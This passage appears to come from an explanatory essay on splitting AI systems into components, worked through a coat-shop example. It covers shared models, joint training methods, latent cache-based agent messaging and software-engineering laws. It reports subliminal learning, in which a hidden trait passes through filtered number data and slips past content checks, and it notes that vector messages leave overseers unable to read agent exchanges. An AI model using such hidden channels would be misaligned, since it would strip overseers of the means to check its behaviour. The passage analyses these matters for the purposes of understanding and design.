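One component can also affect another when a developer uses its output as training data. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. Although the student never received the instruction about cats, it named the cat as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

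Zur and colleagues have proposed that a model's weights tie some numbers to unrelated words, so training that makes the numbers tied to "cat" more likely would also make "cat" more likely. Consistent with this, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the order of the numbers wasn't essential. In small models, replacing every number with a random draw that kept only the teacher's preferences for particular numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. An interface that permits only three-digit numbers would therefore not block the influence, because each number is valid and the trait lies in how often the teacher uses it. Checking the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students may pick up related traits instead.

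Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. In their tests on open models, it was strongest at moderate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the context. One Qwen student that learned a preference for wolves from numbers named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model named it in 8.9%.

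The title of their paper may go too far. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes the service as full-weight fine-tuning. If that description is right, LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

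The effect is much weaker between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two student models on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that favoured cats. The student based on Qwen named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student based on Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in a few per cent, compared with none out of 1,000 before training. The paper also cites other work where traits carried over more readily between different makers' models when the training data was ordinary prose.

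Subliminal learning happens only through training. The coat shop's letter-writing agent won't pick up the claims agent's habits by reading a handoff note, because reading doesn't change its weights. It might pick them up if the shop fine-tuned it on thousands of the claims agent's old notes, especially if both agents ran on the same base model.

### A shared library or a shared database?

Software services aren't always as separate as their interfaces suggest either. Many use the same *library*, a collection of ready-made functions that programmers include in their code. If a library function rounds prices incorrectly, the error appears in every service that uses it, even if they run on different machines and belong to different teams. An update to the library can also break several services at once. A shared model can cause both problems among AI components.

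Unlike a model's developers, though, a programmer can correct the rounding function without changing the date function. She can also search the code for every place that uses the rounding function and retest those places. Functions in a library sometimes affect each other through shared settings or common code, but she can usually trace the connection by reading the code. Training a model adjusts a great many of its weights together, and they aren't divided into a part for refunds and a part for letters.

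The work on features suggests that developers may eventually be able to make more selective changes. Drake and Eberstadt report that an existing method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in one model by blocking certain internal patterns during training. But this is still far from editing a function. In their own experiment, they trained a model on bad medical advice and steered it away from the pattern associated with misalignment, and the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

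One service can use a new version of a library while the others keep the old one, and an AI component can likewise have its own version of the weights. With LoRA, this takes fairly little compute and memory. The adapted model uses W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is the original weights and ΔW is a small add-on. The shop could load an add-on for the letter-writing agent and leave the claims and fraud agents on W₀, so the new training couldn't affect them. All three components would still share any faults in W₀, and the shop would probably have to retrain the add-on whenever it adopted a new base model.

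A shared database is a closer match in another way, because a team that reorganises a table for its own purposes can break programs it doesn't know about, much as in the indexing design that Parnas criticised. Fine-tuning a shared model for one component can cause similar problems in others. But a database has named tables and records, so an administrator can see what changed and decide which service may change it. There is no comparable record of which of a model's weights matter to which task.

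While the system is running, however, components that share a model are better isolated than services that share a database. Services write to their database, so one faulty service can corrupt records that another needs. Instances of a model normally only read its weights. A bad decision by the claims agent can't alter the weights it shares with the fraud agent, and can reach the fraud agent only through a message or later training.

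### What sharing gains

A shared model can spread improvements as well as faults. If training improves a model's understanding of customers' photographs and messages, the claims, fraud and letter-writing agents may all benefit. Wang and colleagues' repair also spread, so the harmless training data did not have to cover every kind of question on which the model had misbehaved.

Components that share a model may also understand each other more easily. If the claims agent describes a tear as "minor", another instance of the same model may be more likely to read the word as the claims agent meant it. This expectation is reasonable but not established. Sharing a model can also make errors harder to notice. If both instances misunderstand the refund policy in the same way, their messages will be consistent, whereas two models that understood the policy differently might disagree often enough for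 an employee to investigate.

For many small businesses, sharing one model may be the better choice even with these risks. A shop that has the resources to test only one model thoroughly may get safer results that way than by testing three badly. It would then need independent checks from something other than another instance of that model, such as its payment records, fixed limits on refunds, or a person.

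### Would models from different makers restore independence?

According to the replacement inference, developers can change one part without disturbing the rest. Developers who run every component on one model can't change that model without affecting all the components. They can regain much of this independence by giving each component its own fine-tuned version, and more by buying models from different companies. If the letter-writing agent runs on one company's model and the fraud agent on another's, retraining one model can't change the other's weights. Subliminal learning is also likely to be weaker between the two models, and the companies are unlikely to withdraw them on the same day.

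Using models from different makers does less to keep mistakes independent. The leaderboard results suggest that good models give many of the same wrong answers, whoever made them. Two brands may even share a base model, since companies can adapt and resell each other's work. A different maker doesn't provide a specification either, so the shop would still have to judge any replacement from samples.

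Using a variety of models can also lower quality. In their simulated job market, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared firms that picked models at random with firms that each used one of the latest models from five companies. The latest models made more similar errors but were more accurate, and the firms that used them hired the best applicants. Choosing a weaker model only because it is different could therefore leave the coat shop worse off.

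The shop can measure the benefit by running both models on old refund claims with known outcomes. If each model wrongly approves or declines 5% of claims and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 0.25%. If both are instead wrong on 4%, the second model disagrees with only a fifth of the first one's mistakes, so it isn't much of a check, even though it comes from another company.

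## What changes when components can be trained together?

Models bought from different companies can't change each other through training. But a coat shop may sometimes want its components to adapt to each other, so that its claims agent learns to write the notes that its letter-writing agent needs.

Conventional software has no close counterpart to training components together. When two services fit together badly, programmers have to rewrite one of them. Programmers also did the work when Amazon split its main program and when Prime Video merged the parts of its video tool. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can do some tuning automatically by rearranging code across function boundaries. But a compiler has to keep the program's results the same, so it can't change what the stock service reports.

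A developer can run the whole help desk on old claims, score the letters it produces, and have a computer adjust several learned components together to raise the score. This is called *joint training*, and nobody has to specify what the components should pass to each other.

### How an error reaches an earlier component

Suppose one component scores the damage in a photograph and another sets the refund. In a simplified version, the damage score is s = a × (length of the tear in centimetres) and the refund is r = b × s pounds, where training sets a and b. With a = 3 and b = 5, a two-centimetre tear gets a score of 6 and a refund of £30. An employee had awarded £40, so the squared error, L, is 100.

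The effect of a on the error is the product of the effects at each step:

dL/da = dL/dr × dr/ds × ds/da = −20 × 5 × 2 = −200.

Raising a by 0.1 should therefore reduce the error by about 20, and the actual reduction is 19, from 100 to 81. The calculation improves the damage component without needing the correct damage score. *Backpropagation* applies the same method to all the weights of a neural network. It works across any boundary that is *differentiable*, meaning that a small change on one side has a small, calculable effect on the other.

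Now suppose the damage component sends a word instead of a number, "minor" for scores below 8 and "serious" for the rest. Raising a from 3 to 3.1 changes the score from 6 to 6.2, but the word is still "minor" and the refund stays the same. The calculated effect is zero, so the computer has no direction in which to adjust a. If a reaches 4, the word changes to "serious" and the refund jumps.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. A model computes a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and converts it into a probability for each possible next token. Once it picks a token, small differences in the hidden state no longer affect the message. In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe text messages as creating "optimization boundaries" between agents. A call to ordinary software usually blocks the error signal too.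 If the stock service reports three coats, its reply doesn't show how the count would change if the request were slightly different.

*Reinforcement learning* can work without this signal. A computer tries different outputs, scores the results, and makes the outputs that led to high scores more likely. But one score for a whole help desk doesn't show which agent was responsible for it.

### Searching and giving written feedback

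The simplest substitutes for backpropagation change the prompts and keep the weights fixed. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 methods for improving systems with several components. One of the earliest, DSPy, runs the system on training examples and keeps the runs with good results. It then copies intermediate steps from those runs into the prompts as worked examples.

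A later method, MIPRO, searches over instructions and examples together. If the help desk had three components and ten candidate prompts for each, there would be 1,000 combinations to test. MIPRO tests only some of them, using a statistical model fitted to the results so far to choose which to try next. This kind of search needs only the final scores, so it works even if the shop can't see inside its models.

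TextGrad imitates backpropagation with written comments. One call to a language model compares the help desk's letter with an employee's version and might report that the letter offered a refund when the customer wanted a repair. Further calls turn this criticism into a suggestion for each component, such as telling the claims agent to record the remedy the customer requested. A model then rewrites each component's prompt to follow the suggestion.

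Written feedback, unlike a score, can explain a failure, but the explanation may be wrong. According to Lee and colleagues, mistakes can accumulate as comments pass back through the system, and the number of model calls grows with the number of components. A method called Trace reduces both problems by giving a model a record of the run and having it revise all the prompts in one call. Lee and colleagues also note that these methods do well in experiments, but that there is little theory to explain when they should work.

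### Giving each component its own reward

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, train a separate *local reward* for each component, which estimates how much its output will help the final result. For the claims agent, their method, Optimas, would work as follows:

1. Run the help desk as far as the claims agent and generate two different notes about the same claim.
2. Run the rest of the help desk several times from each note, and record which note leads to better letters on average.
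3. Repeat this for many claims, and train a reward model to score the more useful note higher.
4. Adjust the claims agent to earn a higher local reward, and keep the change only if the whole help desk also does better on a small set of test claims.

The training in step 3 minimises the loss −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the better and worse notes, and σ converts their difference into a probability. The loss is about 0.13 if the better note scores two points higher and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

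Because each component has its own reward, developers can adjust each one with a method that suits it. They can test new wordings for a prompt, use reinforcement learning on a model's weights, or sample different values for a setting. After each change, Optimas updates the local rewards with a small batch of new examples, because a changed letter-writing agent may need different notes.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on five systems. The table compares it with the best alternative for each system, which might be another optimisation method or no optimisation. The scores use different measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

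| System | No optimisation | Best alternative | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Search of biomedical records | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions needing several facts | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing and checking code | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas achieved an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best alternative across five systems. However, two of the five gains were not calculated against the best alternative in the paper's own results, and correcting them lowers the average to about 10.6%. The gain on product recommendation is also uncertain because scores varied so much between runs. Still, Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. DSPy made product recommendation worse, and none of the other methods tested on the coding system improved it.

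The local rewards scored the more useful of two outputs higher 78% of the time. GPT-4o, after seeing 20 examples, picked the more useful output 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about written feedback, since a model may not be able to tell whether an intermediate message will help the next component. But the test measured how well GPT-4o ranked outputs, not how good its advice was.

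Optimas can also get stuck at a point where changing any single component can't improve the system, but changing two at once still might. Wu and colleagues prove that it reaches such a point under certain assumptions. For example, the shop's claims agent might record a purchase as "28 days ago" while the letter-writing agent expects a date. Recording the actual date might be better only if the letter-writing agent's instructions changed too. A method that accepts one change at a time could then miss the improvement.

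### Training an agent to direct others

Developers can also train an agent to decide how to divide a task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a directing agent that can create subagents and give them tasks to do in parallel. Moonshot trained only the director, keeping the subagents' weights *frozen*, or fixed, and treating their outputs as information from the outside world, like web search results.

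Moonshot gives two reasons for not training all the agents together. Training could become unstable, and the final result is a poor guide to how well each agent worked, since some subagents may fail even when the answer is correct, or work well even when it is wrong.

The director's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁r(parallel) + λ₂r(finish) + r(performance).

The performance term measures success on the task. The parallel term rewards the director for creating subagents, because otherwise it could settle into doing everything alone. But the director could earn that reward by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the finish term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only performance counted at the end.

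Moonshot also limited the number of *critical steps*, which includes only the slowest subagent's steps from each group. If the director takes one step and then starts three subagents that take four, six and ten steps, the total is 11 critical steps instead of 21. Adding a fourth subagent lowers the total only if it shortens the ten-step job.

The system with subagents scored 79.0% on broad searches, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of training the director from that of having more agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists Kimi K2.5 as the only public industrial example in its collection that explicitly reports training a director with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Codex can run agents in parallel and Anthropic's Claude Code can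 use subagents, but the survey doesn't treat either as evidence of such training.

Researchers have also trained a helper while leaving the main model frozen. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes s3, which trains a search agent for an answering model such as Claude. The search agent earns more reward the more its results improve that model's answers compared with ordinary retrieval. Training everything together doesn't always produce the better system. On medical questions, s3 scored 76.6%, compared with 71.8% for Search-R1, an agent trained end to end.

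### Messages made of numbers

Another approach is to make the boundary between components differentiable by replacing the text that passes across it. In 2021 Drexler proposed languages for AI systems that use learned vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. Because small changes to a vector can have small effects, training could improve the language itself.

Recent experiments mostly reuse numbers that models already produce. As a model processes text, it stores vectors called *keys* and *values* for each token in a *key-value cache*, and uses them to decide which earlier tokens matter for the next one. An agent that receives another agent's cache can use the results of that agent's processing without waiting for a written message.

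*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that does this without any training. Several agents run on the same model. Each agent feeds its hidden states back into itself for a few dozen steps instead of writing out its reasoning, then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the final agent writes text. LatentMAS was about four times as fast as agents that exchanged text. Its average accuracy was 2.8% higher when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6% higher when specialists reported to an agent that combined their work.

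These gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, hidden states could be 377 times as efficient as text for one of the models they tested. Yet on some tests that model was no more accurate with hidden states than with text. Much of what a hidden state contains may be unnecessary for the next agent's task.

LatentMAS also doesn't remove the trade-off between handoffs and long contexts. The cache covers the sender's instructions and documents as well as its new reasoning, so the receiver doesn't depend on a summary that might leave something out. But the receiver then has to work with everything the sender had.

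Different models represent information differently, so one can't directly use another's cache. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) keeps both models frozen and trains a network to connect them. With a small Qwen model as the receiver and three different senders, the connected pairs scored about three to five percentage points higher on average than pairs that communicated in text. One pair answered in 445 milliseconds instead of 1,596, mainly because the sender no longer had to write an 80-token message.

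Most of the gain may not have come from combining two models' knowledge. The receiver averaged 37.0% alone, 46.4% when connected to a copy of itself, and 48.0% when connected to a different model. The connection is also far more complicated than a software interface. One connecting network had 478 million trained weights, while the receiver had 596 million.

Yu and colleagues go further with DiffMAS, which trains agents to use each other's caches. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and includes text agents trained on the same examples with the same settings.

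| Test | Text, no training | Text, with training | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 43.4% | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| Elementary science | 84.2% | 81.2% | 85.8% |

On the 2024 mathematics test, training alone was enough to match DiffMAS. Learned communication did better on the other tests, though on the 2025 test it beat trained text agents by only two of the 30 problems. It is also unclear how much of the system Yu and colleagues trained jointly. In their equations, the error signal reaches every agent, but their diagram shows updates only to an add-on for the final agent.

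With all these methods, employees can no longer read what one agent passed to another. Someone at the coat shop could check the claims agent's note against the customer's messages and notice the missing repair request, but they couldn't check a cache this way. Zou and colleagues provide a "debug mode" that converts hidden states into text, which may help people trace mistakes, but the text will leave out any information that words can't capture.

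Some researchers keep part of the exchange readable. *HyLaT* (2026) trains a model to produce messages that combine vectors and ordinary text. *Thought Blocks* (2026) uses a small trained component to write the hidden messages, while the language model stays frozen and produces the final answer as text. An employee could read the text, but the vectors might still affect the result in ways that don't appear in the text.

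### Modules that nobody chose

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) gives a reason to expect more systems whose internal communication people can't read. He argues that many complex tasks don't divide into separate subtasks. For example, while writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to hold an overall impression of them in mind, which he kept revising as he wrote. He didn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

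Ngo objects to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module of an AI system does and how it communicates with the rest, though he doesn't claim that advanced AI will lack modules. He thinks systems built under that requirement will lose to ones that learn their own structure, because people don't know enough about how the best cognitive structures work. In 2019, he could already point to learned representations that outperformed ones designed by people, and to systems trained end to end that outperformed other approaches.

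This is a problem for Drexler's framework because he expects each service to perform a known task. Without that requirement, Ngo writes, each lobe of the human brain could count as a "service". People could then describe almost any AI as a collection of services without learning anything about how it behaves or whether it is safe.

Later experiments only partly support Ngo's argument. Connections between models can carry useful information in a form that nobody designed, and the local rewards in Optimas were much better than GPT-4o at predicting which messages would help. But people chose the components in all these systems. Optimas starts from a fixed list of components, and DiffMAS starts from prompts that give each agent its role. The gains from replacing text have also been modest, and s3 did better than a system trained end to end. A company might accept slightly lower accuracy to get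 messages that its employees can check.

Ngo's case is stronger for tasks that people can't divide sensibly themselves. The experiments used tests with short, checkable answers and mostly small models, so they provide little evidence about work like writing his essay. If learned structure gives a much larger advantage on such work, companies that insist on readable interfaces will find it harder to compete.

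### Who can train what?

The coat shop could train its agents together only if it had enough access to all of them. Companies that sell hosted models usually return text and keep the weights and internal states private. If the fraud and letter-writing models belonged to different companies, both companies would have to cooperate to pass an error signal from one model to the other. The shop could still improve the combined system without changing the closed model, by searching over prompts or training a helper around it, as s3 does with Claude.

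Training also requires computing power and examples. Optimas used the equivalent of about 710 runs of the full system on average, and about 2,000 for the questions that needed several facts. That may be practical for a help desk with thousands of old claims, but less so for a system whose runs take hours or whose results an expert must judge. The shop would also have to decide what to reward. On the questions that needed several facts, the local reward favoured short outputs because the final score penalised unnecessary words. If the shop rewarded short letters, it might train its agents to leave out explanations that customers wanted.

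Connecting models through their internal states takes more work as a system grows. If every pair of models needed its own connecting network in each direction, five models would need 20. Fu and colleagues say keeping the amount of training proportional to the number of models remains an open problem. A connection may also fail on tasks unlike those it was trained on. When Yu and colleagues tested Cache-to-Cache, which its developers had trained mainly on general instructions, it solved none of the AIME math problems. Without the connection, the receiving model solved 43% to 50% of them, depending on its size and the test year.

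Replacing a model can make a trained connection useless. Any language model can read a note that the claims agent writes in English, but a network trained to connect two particular models may not work with a third. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises trained connections for this reason and instead calculates, without training, how to align one model's hidden states with the inputs another expects. Developers could then connect a replacement much more quickly, but they would still have to check whether it used the messages in the same way as the old model.

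### Keeping parts separate but fitted together

When components can be trained together, a troublesome boundary is weaker evidence that they should be merged, because merging is no longer the only way to deal with it. If the claims agent keeps leaving out the customer's preferred remedy, the shop can train that agent to include it and keep the two agents separate. Passing caches can also make a busy boundary much faster. But the more information two agents share this way, the less separate they are in practice. Two agents that run on the same model and pass on their full caches still have different instructions, but otherwise work much like one agent with a long context.

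Joint training mostly weakens the replacement inference. Models can come to depend on each other's errors by accident, as the earlier captioning system showed, but joint training makes components depend on each other deliberately, and that dependence may be part of why the system works well. A developer who replaces one component may then have to retrain the others and test the whole system again. A company that controls every component may be able to automate much of that work, making replacement cheaper than rewriting software by hand. But the components would still depend on each other, and a customer who controls only one of them would gain little from the automation.

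Moonshot's approach keeps the components more independent because its subagents don't adapt to the director. A developer could change the director without retraining the subagents, though changing the subagents might still make the director's learned behavior unsuitable.

The swing inference is also somewhat weaker here. Software teams needed months or years to split a program or recombine it, so they could go too far and take a long time to reverse. An agent like Kimi K2.5's director can handle one request alone and divide the next among dozens of subagents, with no change to its code or weights. Developers can still push such a system too far in one direction, for instance by keeping a reward for creating subagents after that reward has stopped being useful. They can correct this by changing the reward and retraining the director, without redesigning the system.

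## Do the reasons for splitting software apply to AI?

Training the coat shop's components together can make them work together better, but the shop still needs a reason to have separate components. Software companies had several reasons to split a program. It had grown too large for anyone to understand, or too many teams were working on it. A team wanted to release its part on its own schedule, or to add machines only where traffic was heavy. A company might want to control who could read card numbers or issue refunds. These reasons depend on different facts about people and machines, so some may apply to AI and others may not.

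### The limits of human understanding

Kästner and colleagues argue that people divide complex systems, even when the parts don't separate cleanly, because nobody has the cognitive capacity for the whole. Learning algorithms don't share this limit. They can fit millions of weights and find patterns in data that no person could examine. Developers of learned systems can therefore choose whether to divide a task, and Kästner and colleagues see two main reasons to do so, which are to build in what developers know about the task and to reuse models. The captioning system's designers, for instance, could train its language model on captions that came without photographs.

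Other teams entered the same captioning competition with a single model. Developers of self-driving cars have also used both approaches. Baidu's Apollo system combined 18 learned models, while other researchers trained one network to turn raw sensor readings directly into steering angles.

Developers can also achieve both aims without dividing the task. They can build in knowledge through their choice of training examples or network design. They can also reuse one general model for several jobs, as the coat shop does, so reuse is now often a reason to share weights. When a model is too large for one chip, engineers spread its weights across several, but this doesn't give the pieces separate roles.

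One reply is that language models have a capacity limit of their own, since they often use long contexts less reliably. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how this affected an OpenAI team that built a product with Codex, the company's programming agent. The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file. The file left less room for the task and the code, and the agent missed important constraints. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents.

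This limit gives developers a reason to divide the material an agent has to read, but it doesn't require them to divide the weights or even to use more than one agent. The limit also changes as models improve, whereas people's capacity to understand a program has stayed roughly the same since the first large software projects.

Another reply is that people must still test the system and answer for its results. In Lopopolo's project, human checking became the bottleneck as the agents produced more code. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes an approach that keeps people fully accountable for every line they release. But engineers on Lopopolo's team didn't have to review changes, and agents did nearly all the reviewing, so a person can be accountable for code that no human has read.

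Splitting helps with this if it produces intermediate results that a person can judge. An employee at the coat shop can compare the claims agent's decision with the photograph before another agent writes the letter. If a single model turned the photograph directly into a letter, the employee would have less to check. The same would be true if two agents exchanged only internal numbers, so readable results matter more than the number of components.

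### Teams and the systems they build

In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. If two parts of a system communicate, the people who designed them must have agreed on an interface; otherwise, they had nothing to agree on. The links between parts therefore match the links between the groups that designed them, although one group may have designed several parts. In one of his examples, a research company assigned five people to one compiler and three to another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

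The Harvard Business Review rejected Conway's paper because, by his later account, he hadn't proved his thesis. Fred Brooks, who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on managing software projects, later named the idea "Conway's law". O'Reilly's *Conway's Law and System Design*, a chapter of a book on microservices, calls the law almost universally true, but this is a judgement from experience. One team can build a single program or twenty services, so the law gives a company reason to expect separate services only if it has separate teams.

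Conway's reasoning applies to the instructions and tools that people write around a model, but not to the trained network itself, since nobody assigns parts of the weights to different groups. Mason thinks the contradictions in Claude Code's prompt read like the work of separate teams that added to a shared document without testing the result together. He inferred this from the prompt and didn't study how the teams worked, so his explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

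A company might also copy its departments when designing a group of agents. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested such a design for airline, retail and telecom customers. One agent coordinated the work, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. They compared this team with a single agent with the same model and the same limit on generated tokens. After about 7,950 simulated conversations with six models, they concluded that the single agent should be the default over this design. Other ways of dividing the work might do better, but the result gives the coat shop little reason to create a policy agent just because it has a policy department.

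### When AI writes the software

The team-based reason for services assumes that many people write the code. Lopopolo's team started with an empty code repository in August 2025 and had about a million lines five months later, all written by Codex. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. If seven people can do work that used to require several teams, Conway's law predicts fewer services.

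The agents still needed boundaries, and sooner than people would have. The team divided each area of the product into fixed layers and used automatic checks to reject any code that depended on the wrong layer. Lopopolo says companies usually postpone such a strict structure until they have hundreds of engineers, but with agents it was "an early prerequisite". Codex copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones. Engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the results until they automated much of that work.

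*Microskill Architecture* (2026) similarly warns that programming agents without strict boundaries tend to overwrite a program's foundations. It borrows the idea of small independent parts from microservices, but its parts don't run as separate programs. Lopopolo's team also enforced its boundaries by checking the code, which a team can do within a monolith. Services add the risk of network failures, and *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (2026) considers them a demanding test for agents because each service has to work by itself and fit strict interfaces.

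AI-written code therefore weakens the case for services more than the case for well-separated modules. The evidence is limited, since Lopopolo described his own team's project and didn't compare it with a version built from services. He also says nobody knows yet how well such a program will stay coherent over several years. But if AI does remove some of the reasons for splitting ordinary software, people who predict AI's future from the history of software may be relying on a pattern that won't continue even in software.

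### Does adding agents slow a project down?

Brooks's best-known rule is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes time from the people already working. Some tasks have to happen in order, however many people are available. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows faster than the team, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A team of eight has 28 pairs, and a team of 32 has 496.

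Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for a similar effect among agents. They had agents build eight web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. Groups ranged from one to 32 agents, and all used the same model and set of roles. The average number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents (six for a cinema booking system) and then rose. The total number of tokens kept rising.

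Wu and colleagues treat the lowest average as the most efficient group size, but it doesn't show which group did the job most cheaply. Suppose a project needs 32,000 tokens of planning whatever the group's size, plus 2,000 tokens for each agent's own work and 1,000 for each pair of agents. The average per agent is then

32,000/n + 2,000 + 500(n − 1).

In this invented example, the average per agent is lowest with eight agents, at 9,500 tokens. But eight agents use 76,000 tokens in total, while one agent uses 34,000. The average falls at first because more agents share the fixed planning work.

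The scaling experiment also doesn't report how long each group took or how good its applications were. Brooks's rule is about delays caused by adding people partway through a project, whereas these groups had a fixed size from the start. The experiment therefore supports the idea that coordination uses more resources as a group grows, but it can't show whether adding agents to a late project would delay it further.

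Wu and colleagues also tested a remedy from Brooks's book, the *surgical team*, in which specialists work under a central coordinator. If each specialist communicates only with the coordinator, a team of eight needs seven connections instead of 28. They compared this design with MetaGPT, which gives agents the job roles found in a software company, and with the programming agent Claude Code. Each comparison averages results from five web applications.

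| Comparison | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical team / MetaGPT | 84% / 51% | 7,637 / 1,896 | 136 s / 24 s |
| Surgical team / Claude Code | 86% / 82% | 7,437 / 7,280 | 215 s / 160 s |

The surgical team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT, so it may have completed more only because it wrote more. Its small lead over Claude Code came mostly from two of the five applications, and one application accounted for most of the extra time. Neither comparison varied the size of the team.

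*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it counts the tasks that groups of agents completed. When the number of agents doubled from 10 to 20, groups based on OpenAI's o3-mini went from about 103 completed tasks to 187, and groups based on o3 went from about 34 to 73. The larger groups completed more even though coordination became harder and the o3-mini agents sent about a third more messages per task. However, these tasks were separate, and Brooks was writing about a single product whose parts depend on each other. The Minecraft tests by Kim and colleagues, in which every team did worse than a single agent, are closer to his case.

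Brooks's point about training newcomers changes more when applied to AI agents. A new agent can read a project's documents quickly, but every other agent that starts with a fresh context has to read them too. Lopopolo notes that an agent doesn't know about a decision made in a chat, just as an employee who joined three months later wouldn't. After his team put this kind of knowledge in the repository, throughput rose as the team grew from three engineers to seven, which surprised him. The team measured throughput in accepted code changes, which is a weak measure of how quickly a product gets finished.

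Companies that run large groups of agents have adopted some of the remedies that human organisations use. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project because single agents were slow at complex projects. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were split into planners, workers and judges. Central checking may also limit the damage from mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work.

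### Releasing and scaling parts separately

The coat shop can change one agent's instructions in minutes and leave the others alone, so it doesn't need separate models for that. Separate models are more useful when the shop wants to change weights, which takes longer. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Peter Belcak and colleagues, says that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on a single chip, or the equivalent. A team could therefore add or correct a behaviour overnight instead of over several weeks. The shop would still have to test the whole help desk with the changed model, which may take longer than the training.

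For ordinary software, AI may reduce the need to release each part separately. Lopopolo's team accepted changes with few mandatory checks because its agents could correct mistakes quickly, although he says this would be irresponsible for a team that makes fewer changes. A company that can safely release a whole program many times a day gains less from releasing each part on its own.

Splitting conventional software into services lets a company add machines only where it needs them, but splitting an AI system into separate models can increase the number of machines it needs. Agents that share a model can share machines, because any machine with the model's weights can run any of them. Suppose a claims agent needs ten machines in the morning and two in the evening, while a letter-writing agent needs two in the morning and ten in the evening. With one shared model, the company needs 12 machines.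 With two separate models that each need dedicated machines, it needs 20.

Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that specialist models are harder to keep in constant use than a general one. They say newer software can share machines among models more flexibly, but they consider the question unsettled. A business that pays a provider per token doesn't have to manage the machines. The provider pools requests from many customers, which again favours widely used models.

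### Small models for routine steps

The best economic argument for separate models is that many steps don't need a large one. Belcak and colleagues report that running a model with seven billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. They argue that an agent's instructions usually confine a general model to a few repetitive jobs, often with one fixed output format. A small model trained for that format might make fewer formatting mistakes.

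A company could start with a large model and replace it step by step. It would record the model's inputs and outputs, remove private information, and group similar requests together. It would then fine-tune a small model for each common group, using the 10,000 to 100,000 examples that Belcak and colleagues suggest. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and falling back on large ones for difficult cases, such as those involving complex reasoning or safety.

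The saving depends on f, the share of requests that the system passes on to the large model after trying the small one. If a request costs S on the small model and L on the large one, the average price is S + fL. If S is a twentieth of L and f is a fifth, the average is 0.05L + 0.2L, or a quarter of the large model's price.

Maintenance can cancel out this saving. If the large model costs 1p per request, the shop saves 0.75p on each one. If maintaining the small model costs £3,000 a month, the shop needs 400,000 requests a month to break even. A shop with 10,000 requests would save £75 and spend £3,000. The calculation also assumes that the system passes requests to the large model whenever the small model can't handle them, but it doesn't pass on requests that the small model gets wrong with high confidence.

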